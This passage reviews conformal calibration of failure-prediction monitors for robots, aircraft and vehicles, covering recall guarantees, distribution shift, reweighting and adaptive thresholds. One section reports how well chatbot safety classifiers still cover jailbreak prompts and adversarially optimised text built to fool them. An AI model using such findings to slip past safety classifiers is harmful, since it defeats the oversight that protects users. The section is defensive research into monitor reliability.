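The bound does not depend on how often failures occur, and when Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from their driving data, the results changed little. A team could therefore collect failures faster by starting a robot in difficult positions, provided that these failures resemble the ones that occur in use. If the robot fails once in a thousand runs, recording 30 failures would otherwise take about 30,000 ordinary runs.

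Feldman and colleagues found that their monitor's miss rate stayed near its target when the proportions of familiar crashes changed, but rose when an unfamiliar kind became more common. Their simulated drone crashed into pillars on either side of a room, and its starting side affected which pillars it hit. They calibrated the monitor with 25 crashes and a 5% target miss rate, then varied how often test flights began on each side. When the calibration set included starts from both sides, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every test mix. When all the calibration flights had started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as starts from the other side became more common.

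### Recalibrating after a change

If conditions change, Luo and colleagues propose calibrating again. They argue that this is "not prohibitively costly", because most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. Recalibrating also takes very little computation. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports that choosing a new threshold took less than two milliseconds.

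How easy it is to recalibrate therefore depends on how easy it is to collect failures. A team with a good simulator can produce 50 in an afternoon. For the stove and cup tasks, 50 new failures would be several times as many as the researchers originally had. The team also has to notice that conditions have changed, and until it has collected new failures, it is using the old threshold without a guarantee.

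A calibration procedure can also show engineers before deployment that a monitor is too weak. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a procedure that limits both misses and false alarms, and counts a failure as caught only if the alarm sounds by the time the failure begins. It found no suitable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. Whenever it returned a threshold, both targets held on new episodes of familiar tasks. A rival method always returned a threshold, but met its false alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs. The comparison is a little unfair because the rival guarantees its target only on average, so some runs should miss it even when that guarantee holds.

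### Driving and grasping trials, 2022–2023

Luo and colleagues tested their method on two public driving datasets, in work first presented in 2022 and extended in 2023. The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft dataset has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. They took one random trajectory from each scene and used an existing program, Trajectron++, to predict where other road users would go. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user actually came too close, on a distance scale that treats road users ahead of the car as closer than those beside it. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted distance was below a calibrated threshold.

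The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the proved bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. False alarm rates on nuScenes were generally well below 1%.

Not all of these unsafe examples were rare emergencies. The nuScenes calibration split has one trajectory from each of 105 scenes, so 50 to 70 unsafe examples would mean that about half or more of the situations counted as unsafe. The Lyft trials used a much shorter distance limit and had about 50 unsafe examples in a calibration split of roughly 2,400 scenes, which is closer to the scarcity that motivates the method.

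For the grasping experiment, Luo and colleagues used a network that estimates the probability that a robot will pick up an object with a proposed grip. A failure was a grasp that didn't work. The data came from synthetic objects, and they again averaged the results over 100 random splits. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the miss rate from 0.05 to 0.10 and reduced the false alarm rate from 0.11 to 0.04.

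Before each driving trial, Luo and colleagues pooled all their examples, shuffled them, and divided them again into calibration and test sets. Shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable, whatever the original data were like. The miss rates therefore confirm the theorem and its implementation, but they don't test whether exchangeability holds on the road. The random splits of the grasping data have the same limitation. The researchers could have tested this assumption by calibrating on data from Boston and measuring recall in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. The false alarm rates are more informative, because the theorem does not determine them.

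### Fire and smoke alarms

Sandireddy's fire and smoke study, from November 2026, also uses random splits. Its "failures" are images that contain fire or smoke, from D-Fire, a public dataset on which both detectors had been trained. Sandireddy randomly split D-Fire's 4,306 test images in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on the fire and smoke images in one half and measuring the results on the other.

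The study covers two detectors, three ways of turning a detector's output into a single score per image, and miss targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. In all 18 combinations, the average miss rate was at or just below the target. The fixed threshold of 0.5, by contrast, missed about twice as many fire and smoke images with one detector as with the other. At the 5% target, false alarm rates were between 1.2% and 3.0%. At the 1% target, they rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%, because the detectors scored some fires at or near zero and a strict target lowers the threshold towards those scores.

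Sandireddy does not claim that the images match those from a new installation, and warns that the assumption may fail when cameras, scenes or weather change. Even within D-Fire, the test may be slightly too easy. Two of the missed images were near-duplicates, and an earlier check of the dataset had looked only for exact copies. When near-duplicates are split between the two halves, the halves resemble each other more than either would resemble new footage.

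### Simulated flights

Simulation can produce failures without damaging real equipment. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose handling is only partly known. The manoeuvre they studied was one second of rudder in one direction followed by one second in the other. They defined a failure as a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g. The alarm had to sound at least 0.25 seconds before a failure to be useful, so they calibrated the monitor on readings from 0.25 seconds before each failure.

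The researchers generated the failures used for calibration with a flight model supplied by members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. They drew the aircraft's unknown parameters at random from a known range, simulated the manoeuvre, and repeated this until they had 50 unsafe flights. They built 10 such datasets and tested on 500 simulated flights. The measured miss rate was below the target across the range of targets they tried.

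They justify applying the guarantee to real use by treating the real aircraft as one more draw from the same range of parameters. This is reasonable if earlier flight data support the range and the simplified flight model is accurate. Even then, the guarantee is an average over possible aircraft. In their model the parameters fully determine the flight, so if the monitor missed a failure in one aircraft, it would miss it every time that aircraft repeated the manoeuvre. All the flights were simulated, so the monitor has not yet been tested on a real aircraft.

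In the earlier study by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, a simulated drone used its camera to fly through a gate in a photorealistic copy of a real room. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Over 20 random splits, each with 30 failures for calibration, the detector's average miss rate was again below the target. The researchers recommend starting simulated flights from the positions and speeds the drone will have in use, so that they match real flights.

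They also show how to turn a recall bound into a figure that an operator can use:

$$P(\text{failure without an alarm}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure}).$$

The drone failed in 45 of 200 flights, or 22.5%. With a 10% miss rate, about 2.3% of flights would fail without an alarm. To bring that down to 1%, the operator would need a target miss rate of about 4.4%, which requires at least 22 calibration failures. This calculation also assumes that the failure rate in use is close to the rate in the simulator.

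### Real spills

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study robots whose sensors don't reveal everything that matters for safety. In 2026 they added a calibration experiment in which a real robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. A learned model predicts the next moments of the motion and estimates the probability of a spill. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the arm stops. One version of the model uses only a camera, and the other also uses a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

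To get calibration failures, the researchers trained a controller to spill the rice and recorded 50 spills. They set a target miss rate of 12%, which gave a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. They then ran each version 50 more times with a full bottle. Each missed 7 spills (14%), one more than the average of about 6 that the guarantee allows, which is well within chance.

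This is better evidence than a reshuffled dataset, because the test runs were new physical trials rather than a random share of the calibration data. It also supports the argument that when a monitor lacks information, calibration leads to false alarms instead of misses. A camera can't detect whether the bottle is full, and with an empty bottle the camera-only version stopped the arm in 82% of runs, compared with 40% for the version with touch.

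Kim and colleagues assume that the calibration spills are exchangeable with spills in use, and they defend this only by calling exchangeability a "standard assumption". The assumption is easy to accept in their experiment because the same arm and the same spill-prone controller produced both the calibration spills and the test spills. A robot in a working kitchen would have a controller trained to pour properly, so its spills might look different, and collecting 50 of them would take much longer.

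## The case that the bound holds only under conditions like those calibrated on

People who are cautious about recall bounds accept results like those of the spill experiment but doubt that they carry over to new conditions. The theorem covers only failures like the calibration failures, yet new places, weather and faults are much of the reason for having a monitor.

Engineers also tend to remove the failures they already know about. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, retrained TaxiNet on the failures they found, and they warn that retraining can introduce failures of a different kind. A calibration set collected before the retraining then comes from a system that nobody uses any more.

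### Two worlds with the same calibration data

An engineer could record exactly the same calibration failures in two different cases. In the first, failures in use look like the recorded ones. In the second, the aircraft has a worn tyre and leaves the runway from positions where the camera image looks ordinary. The engineer can't tell the cases apart from the calibration data, which lead to the same threshold in both. A rule that guarantees 95% recall in both cases has to sound the alarm for ordinary images too.

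The cost of covering every possible world is easy to calculate. Let $a(D,x)$ be the probability that a rule raises the alarm for image $x$ after calibration on data $D$. (The rule may toss coins, so this can lie between 0 and 1.) If failures in use can follow any distribution $Q$, the guarantee requires

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[a(D,x)] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

One possible $Q$ produces the same image $x$ every time. The average alarm probability must therefore be at least $1-\alpha$ for every image, including images of safe situations, so the false alarm rate is also at least $1-\alpha$. With a 95% recall target, the monitor flags at least 95% of safe situations, which is no better than ignoring the camera and sounding the alarm at random 95% of the time.

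This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the calibration set, so collecting more failures doesn't help against failures of a completely unknown kind. The result matches Luo and colleagues' Proposition 2 for a calibration set with no failures.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about their robot monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. They remark that guaranteeing detection in unfamiliar conditions is impossible without either assumptions about those conditions or failure data to calibrate on. The two-worlds argument is a little stricter, because it implies that recorded failures support a guarantee only for similar failures and that extending the guarantee further requires an assumption.

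Engineers can still get a weaker recall guarantee if they assume a limit on how much failures will differ from those in the calibration data.

### How far recall can fall

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Write $P$ for the distribution of failures behind the calibration set and $Q$ for the distribution of failures in use. Then

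$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

For a fixed threshold $t$, one such event is that a failure scores at least $t$ and sets off the alarm. Its probability under $P$ is the recall on failures like the calibration set, and its probability under $Q$ is the recall in use. The two can differ by at most the total variation distance, so

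$$\text{recall in use} \;\ge\; \text{recall on failures like the calibration set} \;-\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 0.1, a recall of 95% can fall to 85% but no lower. It falls that far only if the change consists entirely of replacing failures the monitor catches with failures it misses. Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at least $1-\alpha$, so the marginal guarantee also weakens by the distance.

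The formula is hard to use. No photograph of one runway could be a photograph of another, so the distance between the two runways' image distributions is 1, and the formula guarantees only that recall is at least zero. The formula also holds for the distance between the score distributions, because the alarm depends only on the score. That distance may be smaller, since different images can receive similar scores. But estimating it requires a sample of failures from the new runway, which an engineer could use to measure recall there directly.

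A mixture is easier to reason about. Suppose that 10% of failures in use are of a new kind, which the monitor catches 20% of the time, and that it still catches 95% of the rest. Recall is then

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.875.$$

The miss rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the misses are failures of the new kind. Tests on recorded failures would still show 95% recall. Lowering the threshold might not help much, because even if the detector then caught every familiar failure, recall would reach only 92% unless it also caught more of the new ones. Feldman and colleagues' simulated drone, which encountered unfamiliar pillars, was a case of this kind.

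### The runway monitor in evening light, 2024

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how changes in lighting and location affected their monitor, which had a recall target of 99.5%. Its training and calibration images showed three runways (KMWH, KATL and PAEI) in the morning and at night. The test images showed those runways and two new ones, KEWR (Newark) and KSFO (San Francisco), in the evening.

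With the usual threshold of 0.5, the monitor caught 98.0% of failures on average. The calibrated threshold raised this to 99.2%. The researchers then added some images from the test conditions to the calibration set and recalibrated, which raised average recall to 99.5%. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8% and then to 87.3%, as more safe images scored above the lower thresholds.

The table gives recall in evening light, with clear skies first and overcast skies second.

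| Runway | In training data? | Threshold of 0.5 | Calibrated threshold | Recalibrated with test-site images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMWH | Yes | 98.8%, 96.5% | 99.5%, 98.3% | 99.7%, 98.5% |
| KATL | Yes | 99.4%, 99.2% | 99.9%, 99.8% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| PAEI | Yes | 98.1%, 97.7% | 99.2%, 98.7% | 99.5%, 99.1% |
| KEWR | No | 95.3%, 96.7% | 98.1%, 98.8% | 98.7%, 99.3% |
| KSFO | No | 99.4%, 99.7% | 99.9%, 99.9% | 99.9%, 99.9% |

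According to the paper's text, recall in the training environments is 99.5% or higher after calibration, but three of its six recall figures for the training runways are lower (98.3%, 98.7% and 99.2%). Average recall is 99.2% on both the training runways and the two new ones. Evening light was enough to bring recall on a training runway below the guaranteed level.

The worst result was at KEWR in clear weather, where the monitor missed 1.9% of failures, nearly four times the 0.5% that the guarantee would allow. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if the test had included only 1,000 failures, the measured miss rate of a monitor with a true rate of 0.5% would usually fall within a few tenths of a percentage point of 0.5%. The calibration set had 40,000 images, so it was not too small either.

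By the formula above, a drop from 99.5% to 98.1% means that the distribution of scores for failures changed by at least 1.4 percentage points. A change that small might raise the miss rate of a monitor with a 5% target from 5% to 6.4%, but it almost quadruples the miss rate of one with a 0.5% target. Stricter targets, which safety-critical systems require, are therefore more sensitive to such changes.

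At KSFO, the detector produced many false alarms instead of the extra misses seen at the other new runway. Recall was 99.9% in both clear and cloudy weather, but accuracy fell to 72.3% in clear weather and 70.1% under cloud, so almost all of the errors must have been false alarms. Nothing in the calibration data indicated which kind of error to expect at each runway.

Calibration cut the average miss rate from 2.0% to 0.8% in conditions that the theorem doesn't cover, and someone who sees the bound as a usable assurance could cite this in its defense. But lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.019 can never reduce recall, so the improvement isn't evidence that the bound holds. The guarantee allows a miss rate of 0.5%, and at 0.8% the monitor missed about 60% more failures than it should have.

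Chakraborty and colleagues write that "we should not expect the guarantees from conformalized prediction to be reflected precisely" under the new conditions. Their reasons are that conformal prediction assumes exchangeable samples, which nobody can ensure across different runways, and that their calibration set contained no images from the new runways or from the evening. They suggest recalibrating with samples from the new conditions and leave a detailed study of this to future work.

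Recalibration fixed the average, but four of the ten figures were still below 99.5%, the lowest being 98.5% for KMWH under cloud. A threshold chosen on images pooled from several places can bound only the average miss rate over images with the same mix. Collecting the extra images also required a simulator. Finding the dangerous positions on a runway, which the labels depend on, took about 15 hours of computing, most of it spent rendering camera images and running TaxiNet on them. An airline can't do that on the spot when its aircraft arrives at an unfamiliar airport on a hazy evening.

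The monitor made two kinds of mistake, and only one supports the cautious view. Many errors came from positions at the edge of the dangerous region, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes. Such cases also occur in the calibration data, so the threshold already allows for them. But one test runway has yellow lines that confuse TaxiNet, and no training runway has such lines. The monitor predicted the resulting failures poorly. They are a real example of the new kind of failure in the mixture calculation, although the researchers don't report how common they were or what share the monitor caught.

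This test was also mild. The researchers varied only the runway, the time of day and the clouds, and kept the same aircraft, camera and TaxiNet. They didn't try fog, snow or a dirty lens. The results show that a 99.5% guarantee can fail after a modest change, but not how badly it would fail after a large one. Later tests on physical robots found much larger losses, although those monitors had bounds on false alarms rather than misses.

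### Why many robot monitors bound only false alarms

Several groups that build monitors for robot arms have concluded that they shouldn't try to bound recall. Their robots learn from human demonstrations, using "generative policies" that produce a range of possible next movements from camera images. Such robots can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose only task was to put a square nut on a peg. In some runs the nut slipped out of the gripper, either early or late. In others it ended up on the peg at one of several angles, or never left the table.

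Xu and colleagues argue that collecting a full set of failures is often infeasible, and that a classifier trained on some failures may not recognise others. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, add that deliberately producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Both groups therefore calibrate on successful runs. They score how unusual each run looks and set the threshold so that a new successful run crosses it with probability at most $\delta$.

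Calibrating on successful runs reverses the hypothesis test behind a recall bound, because the monitor raises an alarm only when a run looks stranger than nearly all known successes. It can therefore flag failures that nobody has recorded. But if a failing run looks just like a successful one, the monitor is about as likely to miss it as to raise no alarm on a success.

Agia and colleagues state that their calibration guarantees neither the detection of failures nor a low false alarm rate for successes in unfamiliar conditions. Römer and colleagues write that the result for their monitor, FIPER, concerns "the ability of FIPER to recognize successes as such, not failures", and that a result about failures would require failure data. Xu and colleagues claim that their monitor, FAIL-Detect, controls only false positives, meaning successes marked as failures.

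### What these monitors caught

STAC, a monitor that Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree. The robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. STAC adds up the disagreement between the overlapping parts as the run goes on and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Since the total can only grow, a successful run causes a false alarm at some point only if its final total is above the threshold. Calibrating the threshold on the final totals of whole runs therefore bounds false alarms over the entire run.

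In one simulated task, two robots folded down the lids of a box, and the researchers changed the size of the box to cause failures. The robots tended to fail erratically, and STAC caught 99% of the failures while flagging 6% of the successes. In another task, two robots had to cover a box with a blanket, and the researchers moved the box outside the range of the demonstrations. The robots confidently put the blanket in the wrong place. STAC flagged 7% of the successes but caught only 12% of the failures.

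Both monitors were calibrated in the same way, on 50 successful runs with a false alarm target of 5%. Based on their false alarm rates alone, the two would have seemed about equally good. The difference between them depended on whether failing robots produced inconsistent plans, and successful runs contain no information about that.

Agia and colleagues expected some failures of this kind, so they paired STAC with a vision-language model, a program that can answer questions about video. In the blanket task, the pair caught 88% of the failures and flagged 11% of the successes. No guarantee covers the pair's missed failures or its false alarms. On a physical robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC alone caught 8 of 10 failures and raised 1 false alarm in 10 successes. Calibration there used only 10 successful runs, too few for even the false alarm guarantee to apply at the 5% level.

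Römer and colleagues later ran STAC on five tasks, choosing their own threshold and how much of each run to sum over. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that the monitor doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 50%. STAC scored 88% on the chair task but only 48% on a task in which a robot sorts blocks by colour, so detecting failures well on one task did not mean it would do so on another.

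The monitor FIPER combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's camera images are, and the other measures how uncertain its next movements are. The alarm sounds only when both are above their thresholds. The pair therefore can't cause more false alarms than either signal alone, so the bound on false alarms still holds. But the pair also can't catch more failures than either signal alone, and there is no bound on missed failures.

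The paper's headline result is that FIPER predicts 92% of failures, but that figure comes from a threshold that the false alarm theorem does not cover. Römer and colleagues compared three ways of setting the thresholds:

| Threshold | Does the false alarm bound apply? | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band that varies over the run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |
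| Simpler varying threshold, set for each moment separately | No | 92% | 35% |

With the two thresholds that have a proof, FIPER missed about a quarter to two-fifths of failures. The paper states that the proof does not extend to the third threshold, but a reader who combined the 92% in the main results with the theorem a few pages earlier would misjudge what the monitor can do.

Xu and colleagues tested a range of scores for FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two physical ones. The best scores had an average balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. A monitor would get 75% if it caught half of the failures with no false alarms, or three-quarters of them with a false alarm rate of 25%. These averages somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice, because they use the best score for each case, and an engineer has to pick a score before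 knowing which will do best.

### When the successes change too

Calibrating on successes doesn't avoid the problem of changed conditions, because successes can change too. When Agia and colleagues altered the size of the box, the robots still closed it in 41% of runs. Three of the alternative monitors in their comparison measured how different the scene looked from the calibration runs. With the altered boxes, all three caught every failure but also flagged every success. That false-alarm rate is almost exactly the one that the two-worlds calculation gives for guaranteeing recall in new conditions.

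FIPER's false alarms show the same effect on a smaller scale. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false alarm targets from 1% to 10%, yet the two thresholds with a proven guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs. About 70% of the test runs used deliberately changed conditions, which the theorem does not cover.

Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors for a physical robot on runs that began with a flat red towel, then tested them with a crumpled one and a blue spatula beside it. For a spill-cleaning task, they calibrated with the usual towels and tested with a green one. Most of the monitors did worse after such changes, and some flagged every run, including the successes. The researchers partly defend these alarms, saying that many of the successes in changed conditions were slow or jerky, so perhaps an alarm was justified. Thresholds calibrated on successes from the changed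 setting worked better, but calibrating them for the crumpled towel required 17 new successful runs.

The same experiments weaken the argument that failures are too scarce to calibrate on. The robot failed in 21 of its 50 test runs with the crumpled towel and in 30 of its 50 runs with the green towel. By the rank rule, either number is enough for a 5% target miss rate. A robot in unfamiliar conditions fails often, so a team that is already collecting new successes there will soon have failures as well. The resulting bound would hold only for that towel and that spatula, though. If the scores separated failures from successes as weakly as they did here, the detector would probably also raise a great many false alarms.

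## The case that the guarantee can be extended to changed conditions

People who hold the third view hope to avoid recording a new set of failures for every towel. They accept that calibration failures alone can't support a guarantee about failures of an unknown kind. So they either assume something about how conditions change or gather information while the monitor is in use, and prove a new bound from that.

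### Reweighting the calibration failures

Suppose engineers calibrated a runway monitor mostly on morning failures, and the airport then moves most of its flights to the evening. If evening failures have become more common but otherwise look the same, the engineers can give more weight to each evening failure in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proved that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right.

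The weight of an input $x$ is a density ratio, which measures how much more common the input is in the new conditions than in the old ones:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Ordinary calibration counts how many calibration failures score no higher than the new case. The weighted version adds up their weights instead, so the p-value becomes

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s(x_i) \le s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i} w(x_i)}.$$

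As before, the monitor stays silent only when $p \le \alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

In the earlier example with nine calibration failures and a 20% target, the threshold was 0.41. Suppose the three lowest-scoring failures (0.62, 0.41 and 0.15) happened in the evening and now have weight 3, while the other six have weight 1. A new evening image that scores 0.3 has a p-value of $(3+3)/(3+15)$, or 33%, which is above the 20% target, so the monitor raises an alarm. It now stays silent only for scores below 0.15.

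This method suits recall bounds because engineers can find the weights without recording any new failures. Strictly, the weights should compare new failures with old failures. But if only the inputs shift, a given image is as likely to precede a failure as it was before, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x \mid Y=1)}{p_{\text{old}}(x \mid Y=1)} = w(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{old}}(Y=1)}{P_{\text{new}}(Y=1)}.$$

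The last fraction is the same for every image, and Tibshirani and colleagues point out that normalising the weights cancels any constant factor. A team can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled camera images, which it can collect in the new conditions without any crashes.

In a 2019 experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using 1,503 measurements and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases on average. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

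Uneven weights also make a calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If 10 of 99 calibration failures have a weight of 10 and the other 89 have a weight of 0.1, the effective size is about 12. With a 5% target, the monitor has to raise the alarm for every new image with a weight of 10, because that image alone makes up 8.4% of the total weight.

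The theorem also requires that every kind of input in the new conditions could have occurred in the old ones. The rarer an input is in the old conditions, the larger its weight and the closer its p-value is to 1, until the monitor always raises the alarm. With the right weights, gaps in the calibration data therefore lead to false alarms. But engineers have to estimate the weights, and the estimate can be small for an image unlike anything in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) proposes estimating them with kernel mean matching, which picks weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average. Better estimates help where old and new inputs overlap, but they can't make up for failures missing from the calibration data.

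Photographs of two different runways never overlap in this sense. Engineers could base the weights on a few features that both runways share, such as brightness, but they would then have to assume that the monitor responds the same way at both to failures with the same brightness. The yellow lines that caused TaxiNet to make errors on one test runway would violate that assumption. Reweighting also doesn't help with a worn tyre, because the camera images don't change, so the weights all stay near 1 and the threshold doesn't move.

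Engineers can instead fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent failures more weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this approach to a 2023 paper by Barber and co-authors. Fixed weights avoid the need to estimate a density ratio, but the guarantee weakens as the new case differs more from the heavily weighted examples.

### When the weights collapse

Estimates of the density ratio can be very inaccurate, as Leong (2026) showed in June 2026 in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong tried reweighting on four classifiers that screen chatbot prompts by estimating the probability that each prompt is harmful. Each classifier represents a prompt as an embedding, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones, used its odds as the density ratio, and limited the weights to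 between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the reweighting had almost no effect. With only 300 calibration prompts and so many features for each, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It assigned every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so all 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the threshold almost where ordinary calibration would put it. The software gave no warning, and the effective sample size was close to its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

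Some of the apparent difference between old and new prompts can come from overfitting. Leong split prompts from a single source into two random groups and trained the same regression on the embeddings from one of the affected classifiers. The regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out prompts. Engineers could run the same check before relying on their weights.

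Leong tried compression with shifted prompts on two classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed the collapse for both. The prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. All of them counted as harmful, so coverage was the share whose prediction set included the label "harmful". It rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. Leong didn't measure whether compression restores coverage under other kinds of shift.

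The fourth classifier, DeBERTa, did not need compression. Reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, but by only 2 percentage points on prompts with added text optimised to fool DeBERTa.

None of these figures comes with a guarantee. The calibration set contained only harmless prompts and the shifted test prompts were all harmful, so more than the inputs had changed. Leong also limited the weights and gave every new prompt the same weight, which the theorem doesn't allow. A prediction set with both labels counts as a success here, and Leong didn't measure how often that happened, so it is unknown how many false alarms the method would raise.

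The collapse matters for recall bounds because it depends on the number of dimensions and examples, not the labels. A team with 50 recorded failures and a large camera network could easily encounter it. Estimating the weights from thousands of unlabelled images should help, and so should compression. But compression discards information, and if that information is what makes the new failures hard to recognise, the weights will look reasonable but be wrong.

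### Assuming a cap on the change

Another approach is to assume that conditions will change by no more than a fixed amount and to make the threshold strict enough for the worst case within that limit. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) builds such a monitor on a theorem by Cauchois and co-authors. The theorem covers a family of distance measures, and the calculation is simplest for total variation distance. If the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is at most $\epsilon$, the engineer runs ordinary calibration with a target of $\alpha - \epsilon$ instead of $\alpha$.

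A team that wants a 5% miss rate and assumes a cap of 3 percentage points therefore calibrates for 2%, which takes at least 49 failures instead of 19. With a cap of 4 points, it needs at least 99. With a cap of 5 points or more, the monitor has to raise the alarm every time. This makes the method hard to use with strict targets. In clear evening light at KEWR, the distribution of the runway monitor's scores for failures moved by at least 1.4 points. A cap large enough to cover that shift would leave no usable threshold for a recall target of 99.5%.

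Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on the simulated altitude of an F-16. They increased the standard deviation of the random variation in altitude from 3 feet to 3.5 feet and estimated a total variation distance of 0.142. The robust version reached the coverage target of 80%, while ordinary calibration fell short. Even this small increase in noise would have ruled out a target of 90% or more.

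They could set the cap because they had data from both conditions. They compared 1,000 simulated flights from each for the aircraft, and 800 runs from each for a simulated robot arm. They say the estimates were for validating the method, and that in practice the cap can be treated as a tuning parameter. A team with 800 recorded outcomes from the new conditions could instead recalibrate on the failures among them.

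Without such data, engineers could measure how much the scores differed between past sites and use the largest difference as the cap, but they would have to assume that the next site will differ no more than those did. The cap may be too small even for conditions that seem familiar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested robust calibration on two simulated cars with a 10% error target. The estimated distances were already 0.142 and 0.159 before the driving conditions were changed, so no permissible cap would have been large enough. Some of that distance may be noise, because one car had only about 60 calibration runs and the other had fewer than 20.

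Lin and colleagues also report that robust calibration covered only 41% of cases for the first car in familiar conditions, compared with 92% for ordinary calibration. This is odd because the robust threshold is always at least as cautious when both methods use the same calibration scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the robust method, but needing to know the cap is a problem in any implementation.

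### Adjusting the threshold after each failure

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without any assumption about how conditions change. Their method adjusts the threshold after each outcome. For a monitor that updates only on failures, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the long-run target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the level used to set the threshold for the $t$-th failure, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the monitor misses that failure and 0 otherwise.

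With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the monitor more cautious. Each catch raises it by 0.05 points. One miss therefore cancels 19 catches, and the level stays steady when the monitor misses one failure in 20.

If the level falls below zero, the monitor raises the alarm for everything and can't miss the next failure. If it rises above one, the monitor stays silent and can't catch the next one. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ failures then limits $m_T$, the share of those failures that the monitor misses:

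$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{\gamma + \max(1-\alpha_1,\ \alpha_1)}{\gamma\, T}.$$

For 1,000 observed failures and a starting level of 5%, the right-hand side is $(0.95+0.01)/(1000 \times 0.01) = 0.096$, so the average miss rate is within 9.6 percentage points of the target.

The 9.6 points apply only to missing fewer failures than the target allows. The average miss rate can exceed the target by at most $0.06/10$, or 0.6 points, because the level can fall by at most $\alpha_1 + \gamma$. The monitor therefore misses at most 56 of the 1,000 failures, in whatever order they come and however bad its scores are. If the scores are worthless, it meets the bound by raising the alarm for everything most of the time.

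*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream. Misses can cluster just after a change. Suppose the monitor catches 500 easy failures in a row, which raises the level from 5% to 30%. If a new kind of failure with very low scores then appears, the monitor could miss 32 in a row before the level drops below zero. A larger step size would shorten that run but make the threshold less stable.

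In 2021, Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a coverage target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell below the target with a fixed level but stayed close to it with the adaptive method. Markets are a convenient setting because the true outcome arrives every day.

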